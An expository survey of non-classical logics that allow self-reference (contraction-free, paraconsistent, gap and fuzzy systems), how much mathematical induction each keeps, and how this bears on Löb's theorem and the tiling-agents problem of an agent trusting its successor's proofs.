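# Which non-classical logics allow self-reference and keep mathematical induction

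## Truth, sets and induction: the background

A formal theory consists of axioms and a logic, which is the rules for drawing conclusions from those axioms. Most mathematics uses classical logic, in which every sentence is either true or false, but not both. A classical theory cannot have a truth predicate that works for all of its own sentences, or a set for every condition its language can express, because either one leads to a contradiction within a few lines. In classical logic, any sentence follows from a contradiction. Logicians call a theory that proves every sentence *trivial*.

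The usual solution is to restrict truth or sets. Alfred Tarski confined each truth predicate to the sentences of a lower language, and standard set theory allows only some conditions to define sets. Since the 1930s, a smaller group of logicians has instead kept the principles about truth or sets and weakened the logic until the contradiction does no harm. Many logics achieve this, but they differ in how much mathematics they preserve. They often lose mathematical induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of the next number whenever it holds of a number, then it holds of all numbers.

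Suppose an agent builds another agent to act after it (a successor agent) and wants to know that whatever the successor proves is true. The obvious way to show this is the soundness argument. The successor's axioms are true and each of its rules leads from truths to truths, so by induction on the length of proofs, everything it proves is true. This argument needs a truth predicate and induction for statements that contain the predicate, so the agent can't make the argument in a logic that allows the predicate but loses that induction.

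### Truth, comprehension and the diagonal lemma

Write T⟨A⟩ for "A is true", where ⟨A⟩ is a name for the sentence A. The T-schema is the principle that for every sentence A,

T⟨A⟩ ↔ A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) splits the T-schema, T⟨A⟩ ↔ A, into two rules, "capture" (from A, infer T⟨A⟩) and "release" (from T⟨A⟩, infer A). In classical logic the rules and the schema are equivalent, but in weaker logics a theory can have both rules without proving the biconditional.

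Each instance of the T-schema covers a single sentence. Compositional truth is stronger because it consists of general laws, such as "for all sentences A and B, their conjunction is true exactly when A is true and B is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) points out that no collection of single instances yields such a law. The soundness argument needs the general laws because "each rule leads from truths to truths" is a claim about all sentences.

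For sets the corresponding principle is naive comprehension, on which every condition defines a set:

y ∈ {x : A(x)} ↔ A(y).

A theory also needs some means of self-reference. Naive comprehension provides it by allowing a set to be a member of itself. A theory of truth gets it from arithmetic, by numbering all the formulas so that statements about formulas become statements about numbers. The diagonal lemma then guarantees that for any formula F(x) there is a sentence D such that the theory proves D ↔ F(⟨D⟩). To construct D, let s(n) be the number of the sentence that results from taking formula number n and putting the numeral for n in place of its variable. Let g be the number of the formula F(s(x)), and let D be F(s(g)). Then s(g) is the number of D, so D is equivalent to F(⟨D⟩). This construction works in any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, whether or not the theory is about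 truth.

### The Liar and Russell's paradox

Applying the lemma to "x is not true" gives the Liar, a sentence L with L ↔ ¬T⟨L⟩. The T-schema gives T⟨L⟩ ↔ L, so L is equivalent to its own negation. Bertrand Russell's paradox uses sets to derive an equivalence of the same form. If r is {x : x ∉ x}, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, then comprehension gives r ∈ r ↔ r ∉ r.

Call either sentence Q, so that Q ↔ ¬Q. The textbook derivation argues by cases from *excluded middle*, the principle that either Q or ¬Q holds. If Q holds, so does ¬Q, and if ¬Q holds, so does Q. Either case gives a contradiction, so the theory is trivial by *explosion*, the rule that everything follows from a contradiction.

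Giving up excluded middle alone does not prevent the contradiction. Alonzo Church tried something close to this, with a system of 37 axioms that kept unrestricted comprehension but restricted excluded middle. Terui (2026) recounts in *On the Consistency of Naive Set Theories over Substructural and Fuzzy Logics* that the system turned out to be inconsistent almost at once. The approach fails because a second derivation of the contradiction does not use excluded middle. Assuming Q gives ¬Q, which contradicts the assumption and so proves ¬Q outright. But ¬Q gives Q, so the theory is again contradictory. Every step is valid even in intuitionistic logic, which has no excluded middle.

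Terui writes out the argument so that every use of an assumption is visible. The argument uses the assumption Q twice, once to derive ¬Q and once to contradict it. *Contraction*, the rule that an assumption used twice counts as one assumption, merges the two uses. Without contraction, the argument shows only that two copies of Q together are absurd, and ¬Q does not follow.

### Curry's paradox, line by line

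Haskell Curry found a version in 1942 that has no negation in it. Let A be any sentence at all, and let c be the set {x : x ∈ x → A}. Write C for "c ∈ c". (For truth, use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence D equivalent to T⟨D⟩ → A, and let C be T⟨D⟩.) The derivation, close to the one that Akama and Miyamoto (2008) give for naive set theory, is this:

1. C ↔ (C → A), by naive comprehension, or by the diagonal lemma and the T-schema.
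2. C → (C → A), the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. C → A, from line 2 by **contraction**.
4. C, from line 3 and the right-to-left half of line 1 by **detachment**, the rule that infers B from A and "if A then B".
5. A, from lines 3 and 4 by **detachment**.

Since A was arbitrary, the theory is trivial. Neither excluded middle nor explosion occurs anywhere, so a logic that merely weakens negation gains nothing. Peter Geach drew the moral in 1955, in words that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) quotes: to keep naive truth or naive classes, "we must modify the elementary rules of inference relating to 'if'". (Löb's theorem, a limit on what a theory can prove about its own proofs, has a proof of the same shape.)

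Contraction-free and fuzzy logics stop the derivation at line 3. Deleting the contraction rule is often not enough, because other features of a logic can have the same effect. Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic has no contraction for →, but if A ⇒ B is defined as A → (A → B), then ⇒ obeys contraction, and a Curry sentence built with ⇒ makes the theory trivial. Terui proves more generally that no logic that extends the basic contraction-free logic and has finitely many truth values can consistently have a fixed point for every formula. Fuzzy systems for naive truth therefore use infinitely many values. The law "((A → B) and A) → B" can also restore the paradox. Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn showed in 1979 that it yields Curry's conclusion whenever "A and A" is interchangeable with A and the conditional obeys modus ponens.

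One can also prove line 3 without citing contraction. Suppose C. Line 2 then gives C → A, and using C again gives A. Discharging the supposition yields C → A. This argument uses the supposition twice, and it uses *conditional proof*, the rule that turns a derivation of A from C into the conditional C → A. Some logicians forbid the double use. Others, including Hartry Field (2008) and Jc Beall (2009), allow it but give up conditional proof.

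In paraconsistent logics, explosion is invalid, so a contradiction does not entail every sentence. Whether Curry's argument goes through in such a logic depends on the conditional. In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, LP, a sentence may be both true and false, and "if A then B" is short for "not A, or B". Contraction is valid there, but detachment is not. If A is both true and false and B is only false, then A and "not A, or B" are both true, but B is not. The derivation therefore cannot continue past line 3. Field notes in *The Power of Naive Truth* that detachment and explosion are equivalent rules for this conditional, so LP could not have kept one without the other.

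Gap-based logics let a sentence be neither true nor false. The main one, K3 (after Stephen Kleene), lacks excluded middle but keeps explosion and detachment. When "if" again means "not … or …", "if C then C" is an instance of excluded middle and so is not a theorem. Line 1 fails for the same reason. One may replace C by C → A anywhere in an argument, but C ↔ (C → A) is not provable. This is the case mentioned earlier, where a theory has capture and release but not the T-schema as a biconditional.

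The probabilistic systems leave the logic classical and change the principle about truth instead, so they stand outside this classification.

### Peano arithmetic and two forms of induction

Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms state that 0 is not the next number after anything, that different numbers have different next numbers, and how to work out sums and products step by step. Induction completes it. As an axiom schema it supplies one axiom for each formula A:

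A(0) ∧ ∀n (A(n) → A(n+1)) → ∀n A(n).

Stated as a rule of inference, mathematical induction lets us conclude that A holds of every number once we have proved A(0) and derived A(n+1) from the assumption A(n).

In classical logic the difference between the induction rule and the schema doesn't matter, because the schema follows from the rule. The proof assumes that for every n, if A(n) then A(n+1), uses detachment to get from A(n) to A(n+1), applies the rule, and discharges the assumption by conditional proof. Each of these moves is missing from some non-classical logic. Halbach and Nicolai, in *On the costs of nonclassical logic*, study a logic with truth-value gaps in which the rule is sound and the schema is not. The schema can fail when A(n) is the Liar sentence for every n, because every part of the axiom then lacks a truth value, and so does the axiom.

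Contraction also matters, because it allows an assumption to be used more than once. Getting from A(0) to A(1000) takes a thousand uses of the induction step. If the step is a theorem, as in the induction rule, it can be proved again whenever it is needed, even without contraction. But in the induction schema the step is an assumption, and a contraction-free logic requires a separate copy for each use. The schema is therefore a much stronger claim than the rule in such a logic, and readers need to know which form is meant when a system is reported to "have induction".

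The other variable is which formulas A may be. Peano arithmetic on its own allows arithmetical formulas only. *Full induction* also allows formulas that contain the new truth, membership or probability symbol. For truth over classical logic, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out exactly what this adds. Take a truth predicate restricted to arithmetical sentences, so that no paradox threatens:

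| Added to Peano arithmetic | New arithmetical theorems? |
|---|---|
| T-schema, with full induction | none |
| Compositional truth, induction for arithmetical formulas only | none |
| Compositional truth, with full induction | yes, including the consistency of Peano arithmetic |

In the last case the soundness argument works. It uses induction for the formula "every sentence with a proof of at most n lines is true", which ordinary induction does not cover because the formula contains T. Given the compositional laws, the argument needs only induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded ("for every x below t"), and this is equivalent to the statement that all theorems of Peano arithmetic are true. Every natural theory so far studied that extends the compositional laws and proves anything new about arithmetic is at least this strong.

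In set theory the numbers are themselves sets, and full induction covers conditions containing ∈. Under naive comprehension every condition defines a set, so the single statement "any set that contains 0, and contains the next number after each number in it, contains all numbers" implies every instance of the induction schema.

Halbach and Nicolai do not think full induction is a further assumption about truth that a cautious theorist might decline. Mathematicians apply induction to any vocabulary, and nobody asks for a fresh justification when the vocabulary belongs to physics. Halbach and Nicolai concede that this will not persuade someone who thinks classical reasoning about truth is incorrect, since that person will think the general principle of induction was wrong all along. The dispute hardly matters for the successor problem, because the soundness argument cannot be completed without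 induction for the truth predicate, whatever the reason for withholding it.

### Non-standard numbers and ω-inconsistency

The axioms of Peano arithmetic have models other than the ordinary natural numbers. We can show this by adding a new name *c* and the axioms *c* ≠ 0, *c* ≠ 1, *c* ≠ 2, and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these new axioms, and those finitely many are all true if *c* stands for a large enough ordinary number. So no proof reaches a contradiction, and the enlarged theory has a model. All the axioms of Peano arithmetic, including induction, are true in that model, but *c* stands for an element greater than every ordinary number. Logicians call the ordinary numbers *standard*, and a model with such extra "infinite" elements *non-standard*.

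The same theory is ω-inconsistent. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number lacks the property. Here the property is being equal to *c*. The theory is consistent, but every model of it contains nonstandard numbers.

That toy is clearly not a theory of the ordinary numbers, but the same thing happens to theories of truth that people have seriously proposed. The Friedman–Sheard theory, FS, is classical, has compositional laws for all its sentences, and replaces the T-schema with two rules that make a sentence provable exactly when the statement that it is true is provable. Vann McGee's results show that FS is ω-inconsistent, though its purely arithmetical theorems are all correct. An agent reasoning in an ω-inconsistent theory might be able to prove that its successor errs at some step, and also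 prove for step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on that no error occurs there, which would leave it unclear what the agent should do.

A theory with compositional truth but only arithmetical induction has models in which the sentence "0 ≠ 0 or 0 ≠ 0 or …", with a non-standard number of repetitions, counts as true although every disjunct is false. Full induction rules this out because a single "0 ≠ 0" is not true, and adding another to an untrue disjunction never makes it true, so no number of repetitions does.

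### Measuring strength

Logicians compare theories by their *proof-theoretic strength*, roughly how much arithmetic they prove. They measure this strength with ordinals, which label the lengths of ever longer orderings. The usual order of the numbers has length ω. Placing all the even numbers before all the odd numbers gives an ordering of length ω + ω. More elaborate rearrangements have lengths ω², ω^ω and beyond. The limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on is ε₀ ("epsilon-nought").

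*Transfinite induction* along such an ordering is the principle that if a property holds of an element whenever it holds of all earlier ones, then it holds of every element. The longer the ordering, the stronger the principle. Gerhard Gentzen showed that Peano arithmetic proves it for every ordinal below ε₀ but not for ε₀ itself, so ε₀ measures the strength of Peano arithmetic. The proof for ordinals below ε₀ takes a formula A and forms a new formula A′(a): "for every b, if A holds everywhere below b, then A holds everywhere below b + ω^a". Induction for A′ up to some ordinal a gives induction for A up to ω^a. Repeating this step builds towers of exponents that approach ε₀. Each repetition nests one conditional inside another, and the proof has to introduce and detach them all, so a logic with a weak conditional cannot carry it out.

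Theories of truth can be measured more concretely against the hierarchy of *ramified truth*, in which adding levels makes more arithmetical sentences provable. The hierarchy starts with arithmetic and adds a predicate T₀ for the truth of arithmetical sentences. It then adds T₁ for sentences that may contain T₀, T₂ for sentences that may contain T₀ and T₁, and so on. A predicate T_ω follows all the finite levels and covers sentences from any of them, and the series continues through the ordinals. No predicate applies to a sentence that contains that same predicate, so the Liar cannot arise and the logic stays classical.

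A self-referential theory has only one truth predicate, and theories differ in how many levels of the hierarchy that predicate can reproduce. FS reproduces only the finite levels. KF and PKF, which are often compared in this literature, are two axiom systems for Saul Kripke's conception of truth. KF (for Kripke and Solomon Feferman) uses classical logic and reproduces the levels below ε₀; its partial counterpart PKF uses a logic with gaps and reproduces only those below ω^ω. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) explains these limits: each theory proves transfinite induction for formulas containing T up to just that ordinal, and the compositional laws convert the induction into levels of truth. A strengthening of KF reaches the much larger ordinal Γ₀, which is the strength of *predicative analysis*, the part of the theory of real numbers that avoids circular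 definitions.

### Four ways to lose induction

A system that tolerates self-reference can fail to deliver induction in four different ways.

Adding induction to a theory may make it trivial. Cantor–Łukasiewicz set theory combines naive comprehension with Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic, and *On arithmetic in the Cantor-Łukasiewicz fuzzy set theory* (2005) shows that one cannot consistently add a set of natural numbers that obeys a simple induction schema. The only options left are to weaken the induction or change the logic again. According to Terui, it is still an open question whether the set theory is consistent even without the numbers.

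A logic can also keep induction but have a conditional that does not detach, meaning that Q does not always follow from P and "if P then Q". LP is an example. Every classically valid formula is also valid in LP, and the induction schema holds in arithmetic based on LP. But someone who has proved A(0) and the induction step still cannot always use the induction axiom to infer that A holds of all numbers, because that inference is a detachment. For an agent, this is close to having no induction, unless it can show separately that the sentences involved are not both true and false.

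In other systems induction holds only over non-standard numbers. Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz’s Infinitely Valued Logic*, proved that Peano arithmetic in this logic collapses into classical Peano arithmetic, so the numbers behave classically, and there is still room for a truth predicate. Restall then showed that adding one with the T-schema makes the theory ω-inconsistent, and called the addition "not pleasing". "All numbers" in such a theory cannot mean just 0, 1, 2 and so on, and "all proofs" has the same problem because proofs are coded by numbers.

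The mildest loss is that induction holds, detaches and applies to the standard numbers, but proves less than it would classically. PKF is the standard case. Halbach and Nicolai traced its weakness entirely to induction for formulas containing T. When induction is restricted to arithmetical formulas, PKF proves exactly the sentences that KF, under the same restriction, proves to be true, so the weaker logic loses nothing in reasoning about truth as such. They conclude that a non-classical logic of truth damages mathematical reasoning, and that nobody should expect to contain the damage. That now looks too pessimistic as a general claim. *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (Fischer, Nicolai and Dopico Fernandez 2020) adds to PKF's logic a conditional strong enough for Gentzen's proof of transfinite induction, and recovers the full strength of KF. In the resulting system, however, a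 sentence and its truth are interchangeable only when the sentence does not contain the new conditional.

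## What an agent needs from its logic to trust a successor

How much induction an agent's logic needs depends on what the agent has to prove about its successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) formalizes this question. In the paper, an agent has a goal G and reasons in a formal theory S. It takes an action b only after proving in S that b → G, "if I do b, the goal is achieved". The same rule applies when the action is building a successor. An agent *tiles* if it approves building agents much like itself, which approve further agents in the same way.

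Suppose the successor follows the same rule but reasons in a theory S′. The parent usually can't predict which action the successor will choose, and it would gain little from a successor whose every choice it could work out in advance. It knows only that whatever b the successor does, the successor will first have proved b → G in S′. Write □′A for "S′ proves A". To conclude that the goal will be achieved, the parent must prove in S, for every action b,

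□′(b → G) → (b → G).

This is a case of the *soundness schema*, □′A → A, or "if S′ proves A, then A".

An agent needs to trust its successor's proofs even if its goal is not all-or-nothing. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the default. To approve a successor with the same design, the parent reasons that the successor will either take its default action or have a proof that its choice is at least as good. The second case supports approval only if the parent can trust that what the successor proves is true.

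A machine can run into the same difficulty without building a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to look for proofs in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine learns that A is provable, but it can't infer A without fetching the proof and checking every line. One could program the machine to treat "A is provable" as permission for whatever A permits. But the machine might prove only the disjunction "A, or A is provable", without proving either half, and then it still couldn't act.

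### Löb's theorem, line by line

The obvious choice is to let parent and successor use the same theory. Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 rules this out for classical arithmetic. It states that if S proves □A → A, where □A means "S proves A", then S already proves A. The proof uses three facts about provability, which hold in any theory with enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs:

- If S proves A, then S proves □A.
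- S proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- S proves □A → □□A.

Now suppose that S proves □A → A for some sentence A. Then S also proves each of the following lines.

1. □A → A, by hypothesis.
2. D ↔ (□D → A), for a sentence D that the diagonal lemma supplies.
3. □(D → (□D → A)), from the left-to-right half of line 2, by the first fact.
4. □D → □(□D → A), from line 3 by the second fact.
5. □D → (□□D → □A), from line 4 by the second fact again.
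6. □D → □□D, by the third fact.
7. □D → □A, from lines 5 and 6 by **contraction**.
8. □D → A, from lines 7 and 1.
9. D, from line 8 and the right-to-left half of line 2.
10. □D, from line 9 by the first fact.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10 by **detachment**.

Line 7 needs contraction because it uses the assumption □D twice. Line 5 turns one copy into □□D → □A, and line 6 turns the other into □□D. No other line needs contraction. The argument also uses line 8 twice, but line 8 is a theorem, so reusing it doesn't require contraction.

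If S proves □(b → G) → (b → G) for every b, then by Löb's theorem S proves b → G for every b, and the tiling agent believes that every action achieves its goal. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent proves that the default action is the worst one available. When A is "0 = 1", the hypothesis □A → A amounts to the consistency of S, and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency.

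An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let S₀ be standard set theory, and let each Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ plus the soundness schema for Sₙ. An agent that uses S₇ can approve a successor that uses S₆, and so on. After seven such steps the agents reach S₀, the weakest theory in the sequence, so nobody regards this as a satisfactory solution.

Considering only proofs of limited length, as any real agent must, doesn't help either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded form of the theorem due to Andrew Critch. Suppose S proves, for all large k, that if φ(k) has a proof of length at most k then φ(k) holds. Then for all sufficiently large k, φ(k) does have a proof of length at most k. Programs that can read each other's source code can use Critch's version to prove that they will both cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists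 as an open problem how much longer the proof of A must be than the proof of □A → A, so it isn't known at what proof lengths the obstacle starts to matter in practice.

### Does dropping contraction remove the obstacle?

In a contraction-free logic, the proof as written fails at line 7. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, found that the argument for Gödel's theorem needs contraction only for sentences of the form □A. They also built a contraction-free modal logic with self-referential sentences that satisfies the three facts about provability, but in which the theorem, stated inside the system, fails. The system, which they call a toy, contains no numbers.

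The result for arithmetic is less encouraging. Beklemishev and Shamkanov report that a version of Peano arithmetic over affine logic, which lacks the general contraction rule, keeps contraction for sentences of the form □A. Gödel's theorem therefore still applies to it.

We can expect the same of many systems, because the sentence □D, which states that some number codes a proof of D, is arithmetical even when D contains a truth predicate. Restall showed that Peano arithmetic in Łukasiewicz's infinitely valued logic collapses into classical arithmetic, so contraction holds there for every arithmetical sentence, including □D. The remaining lines of the proof need only a conditional that is transitive and obeys modus ponens. A logic that gives up contraction for truth but has classical arithmetic is therefore still subject to Löb's theorem. To escape the theorem, it would also have to give up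 contraction for statements about proofs, and it is doubtful that it could then prove much about a successor's proofs.

### The soundness argument and its weak step

Löb's theorem shows that an agent can't have the soundness schema for its own theory. But the soundness argument looks like a way to prove that schema, so the argument must break somewhere. Suppose that S has a truth predicate for all its own sentences, with compositional laws and full induction. The argument runs:

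1. Every axiom of S is true.
2. Every rule of S leads from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the number of lines in a proof, everything S proves is true.
4. "0 = 1" is not true, so S does not prove it, and S is consistent.

If S is consistent, has a computable list of axioms and satisfies the three facts about provability, Gödel's second theorem implies that S cannot prove all the steps. With naive truth, proving them all would make S trivial. "Everything S proves is true" gives □A → T⟨A⟩, which the T-schema turns into □A → A for every sentence A. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove every A.

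In his 2006 paper *Truth and the Unprovability of Consistency*, Hartry Field asked which step fails. The answer depends on the theory of truth, but he argued that step 2 fails in theories that keep naive truth. For example, the claim that detachment preserves truth means that, for all A and B, if A and A → B are true, then B is true. Given naive truth, each instance of this amounts to "(A and (A → B)) → B", which Meyer, Routley and Dunn showed brings back Curry's paradox. A theory can therefore use detachment, but it would become trivial if it also stated that detachment preserves truth. Field concluded that one can accept a rule of inference as valid without believing that it preserves truth.

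This may well be right as an account of human reasoning, but it is not much help to an agent deciding whether to trust a successor. The agent needs a general opinion about detachment to approve the successor's use of it, even though it can use the rule itself without one.

The diagnosis also doesn't cover every case. A classical theory might keep only the release half of the T-schema, T⟨A⟩ → A. For the Liar sentence L, which is equivalent to ¬T⟨L⟩, this gives T⟨L⟩ → L, so the theory proves ¬T⟨L⟩ and therefore L. It thus proves L and also proves that L is untrue. *Truth, Field, Montague, and Robinson Arithmetic*, by Schwarz, discusses Field's use of a result by Richard Montague. If truth is also closed under detachment and covers the theorems of first-order logic, then the theory proves that some instances of the release schema are untrue, so it refutes step 1 rather than merely failing to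 prove it.

*A Note on the Unprovability of Consistency in Formal Theories of Truth*, a reply to Field in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*, describes theories in which step 1 fails because they cannot prove the general statement that all their axioms are true. They do not prove that any axiom is untrue or that any rule fails to preserve truth. The paper attributes the failure to the fact that no finite list of axioms suffices for these theories.

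In a contraction-free logic, the argument can fail at step 3. Such a logic can often state the law about detachment harmlessly in nested form, as T⟨A → B⟩ → (T⟨A⟩ → T⟨B⟩). But suppose the induction hypothesis is "every line up to line n is true", and line n+1 follows by detachment from two earlier lines, A and A → B. The argument uses the hypothesis twice, once for each of those lines. Without contraction, one copy of the hypothesis is not enough, so this argument does not prove the induction step as a conditional.

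Weaver shows that a system can complete the first three steps and fail only at the last. The system adds to arithmetic a predicate "is assertible", which means roughly that there is a perfect justification for the sentence. Sentences containing the predicate obey intuitionistic logic. The system has full induction, laws relating assertibility to the connectives and quantifiers, and capture, which lets it infer "A is assertible" from any A. A further axiom states that all the others are assertible. The system can then prove, by induction on the lines of a proof, that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible.

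The system does not prove its own consistency, because it lacks release, the principle that whatever is assertible is so. Adding release would make the system inconsistent. Let L be equivalent to "L is not assertible". Assuming L gives "L is not assertible" directly and "L is assertible" by capture, so the system proves ¬L. With release, ¬L would yield "L is not assertible", which is equivalent to L and so contradicts ¬L.

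Weaver proposes that the machine act on "A is assertible" where it would have acted on A. This solves the disjunctive problem. A is assertible by capture if it holds and by the soundness theorem if it is provable, so the machine may act in either case. Confidence that acting this way is safe has to come from outside the system. Weaver provides it by proving that, if the axioms of the underlying arithmetic are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, never proves that such a sentence is assertible, never proves that its assertibility is assertible, and so on.

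### The procrastination paradox

A theory can be consistent, let agents trust their successors, and still lead every agent to fail. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or it can do nothing, in which case an identical agent faces the same choice at the next step. In Fallenstein and Soares's account, the agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its successor will either press it at the next step or have found a proof that it will be pressed later. Because the agent trusts that what its successor proves is true, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that it doesn't need to press it now. Every later agent reasons in the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

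If all the agents share one theory with its own soundness schema, Löb's theorem already makes that theory trivial. The paradox is more interesting for theories that avoid triviality, such as the endless sequence Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed, in which each theory proves the soundness schema for the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, notes that these theories are consistent but prove false statements. In the button case, an agent using one of them proves that some later agent will press the button. But each agent's decision is a finite computation, so the theory also proves that agent 0 does not press, that agent 1 does not press, and so on, which makes it ω-inconsistent. It has models in which the button is pressed, but only at a non-standard step that no actual agent reaches.

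So ω-inconsistency is a practical defect in an agent, even though it can look like a technicality about unusual models. The agent keeps expecting a success that never comes, and it never runs into a contradiction because its beliefs agree with everything it can ever observe. The same defect appears in a system that Christiano and others built from probabilities instead of proofs, so it isn't specific to proof-based agents.

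An agent using ordinary set theory presses the button itself, as it should, because it can't prove that its successor will. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the Löbian obstacle is useful in this case, and that any way around it must avoid bringing the paradox back.

Fallenstein reports a partial solution, found with Paul Christiano, that meets this condition within classical logic. Let Sₙ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent". If set theory is consistent, then for any particular n, Sₙ can prove by computation that n codes no such proof, and so proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. All these theories are then also sound, and from some point on they have the same proof-theoretic strength, so later agents need not be weaker reasoners.

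Consistency is enough for goals that require something never to happen. Suppose Sₙ₊₁ proves that a certain disaster never happens, where a computation can check whether it has happened by time t. If the disaster did happen at some time, Sₙ₊₁ could also prove that it happened, and would therefore be inconsistent. So Sₙ proves that such theorems of its successor are true. The method doesn't work for "eventually" goals, such as pressing the button, which is presumably why it avoids the paradox. An agent has reason to adopt a non-classical logic only if that logic improves on this method.

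Weaver's assertibility system also avoids the paradox, by the safety theorem. If the button is never pressed, "the button is pressed" is a false arithmetical sentence about the agents' programs, and the system cannot prove it assertible. An agent that presses unless it has such a proof will therefore press. But trust weakens with each generation. When a successor acts on a proof that A is assertible, its parent can conclude only that the assertibility of A is assertible, and without release the parent has no way to remove the extra layer.

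### Logics designed around the obstacle

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) tries to prevent Löb's theorem from arising. It uses modal logics with an operator for "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" in place of provability. Löb's proof works for such an operator given self-referential sentences, distribution over conditionals, belief in every theorem, and *positive introspection*, the principle that an agent who believes A believes that it believes A. The standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy all of these once they allow self-reference. They also assume that knowledge is true or that belief is consistent, and Löb's theorem contradicts those assumptions.

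Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection. In one of his two logics, an agent that believes A need only find it reasonable that it knows A. In the other, which is weaker, the agent's evidence need only be compatible with its knowing A. Löb's theorem is no longer derivable, belief is consistent, and whatever the agent knows is true. The underlying logic is classical, and neither system contains arithmetic or induction.

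It's hard to see how this could help the tiling agent. When the operator is provability in a theory with enough arithmetic, introspection is not optional, because it is the third derivability condition and the theory proves it by reasoning about how proofs are checked. Even if the agent could weaken it, that would not be enough, because *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (2025) shows that versions of Löb's theorem hold with weaker forms of this condition.

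The knowledge operator has a more serious problem, Montague's paradox, which doesn't use positive introspection. Let M be equivalent to "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, then M would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know M. This conclusion is equivalent to M, so M is a theorem, and by the rule that the agent knows every theorem, the agent knows M, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach defends the logics with the usual soundness proofs for modal logic, but those proofs do not allow for a sentence like M. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) similarly objects that soundness proofs in general establish nothing if their own premises are inconsistent. Ahrenbach insists that realistic agents can form self-referential sentences, so the knowledge operator fails by his own standard.

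This argument doesn't apply to the belief operator, because beliefs may be false. But if we add arithmetic and the principle that an agent who believes every instance of a generalization also believes the generalization, all the conditions of McGee's theorem on ω-inconsistency are met and the button problem returns.

Other recent work changes what the agent must prove and keeps the logic unchanged. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, has the agent prove that safety proofs will exist instead of proving safety directly. This idea is similar to Weaver's widened permissions. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded period.

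In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proofs with expected utility, where Löb's theorem doesn't apply. They show that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that utility depends only on outward behaviour. This is because for every self-modifying policy there is one that behaves identically without self-modification. But such an agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust. For an agent that decides step by step, they need an additional assumption, roughly that its separate choices never get stuck in a pattern worse than some other policy. They acknowledge that this comes close to assuming the trust they wanted to explain.

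Hardly anyone in this literature has tried a different logic. Of the posts listed on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, only one has a non-classical logic in its title. It is a "very early draft" from 2015 on paraconsistent agents. Most of the relevant evidence comes from logicians who were interested in truth and sets, not successor agents.

### Three questions for each system

To judge what these systems offer an agent, one can ask three things of each.

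1. **Does it stay non-trivial with full induction?** If it does, it still matters whether induction holds as a rule or as an axiom schema, and whether the conditional in it detaches.
2. **Can its numbers be standard?** If every model has non-standard numbers, "some agent will press the button" can be a theorem although no agent ever does.
3. **Can an agent using it prove that a successor's proofs are reliable?** Where Löb's theorem applies, the answer can't be an unqualified yes for a successor with the same theory. A partial yes has to specify how strong the successor's theory may be and which sentences the trust covers. It also has to specify whether the agent may conclude A itself or only something weaker, such as that A is assertible.

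## Naive set theory without the contraction rule

The paradoxes of the Liar, Russell and Curry all use some assumption twice, so the most direct remedy is to delete contraction from the logic and keep everything else. V. N. Grishin did this in the 1970s. According to Ghosh (2024), in *An Exploration of Contraction Free Arithmetic*, Grishin seems to have been the first to study classical logic without contraction, and the purpose was to keep unrestricted comprehension. Andrea Cantini, Uwe Petersen and Kazushige Terui later developed set theories of this kind. The version described here is built on FLew, which is intuitionistic logic minus contraction. (The name abbreviates "full Lambek calculus with exchange and weakening".)

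Cantini (2008) explains in *Naive abstraction and truth* that in such a logic, A → B means roughly that B follows from A by a deduction that uses A at most once. The logic therefore has two kinds of "and". A ⊗ B supplies both A and B, while A ∧ B supplies only one of them, whichever the reasoner picks. So A → A ∧ A is a theorem, but A → A ⊗ A, which is contraction, is not. Naive comprehension takes the form of two rules that let one replace A(t) with t ∈ {x : A(x)}, or the reverse, in an assumption or a conclusion.

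### Why the theory is consistent

The consistency proof concerns the *cut* rule, which lets a proof use a lemma. If A follows from some assumptions, and B follows from A and some others, then the rule concludes B from all the assumptions together. *Cut elimination* rewrites any proof into one without lemmas. Every other rule builds its conclusion from its premises, and none can derive an absurdity from no assumptions. So if cut elimination works, the theory is consistent.

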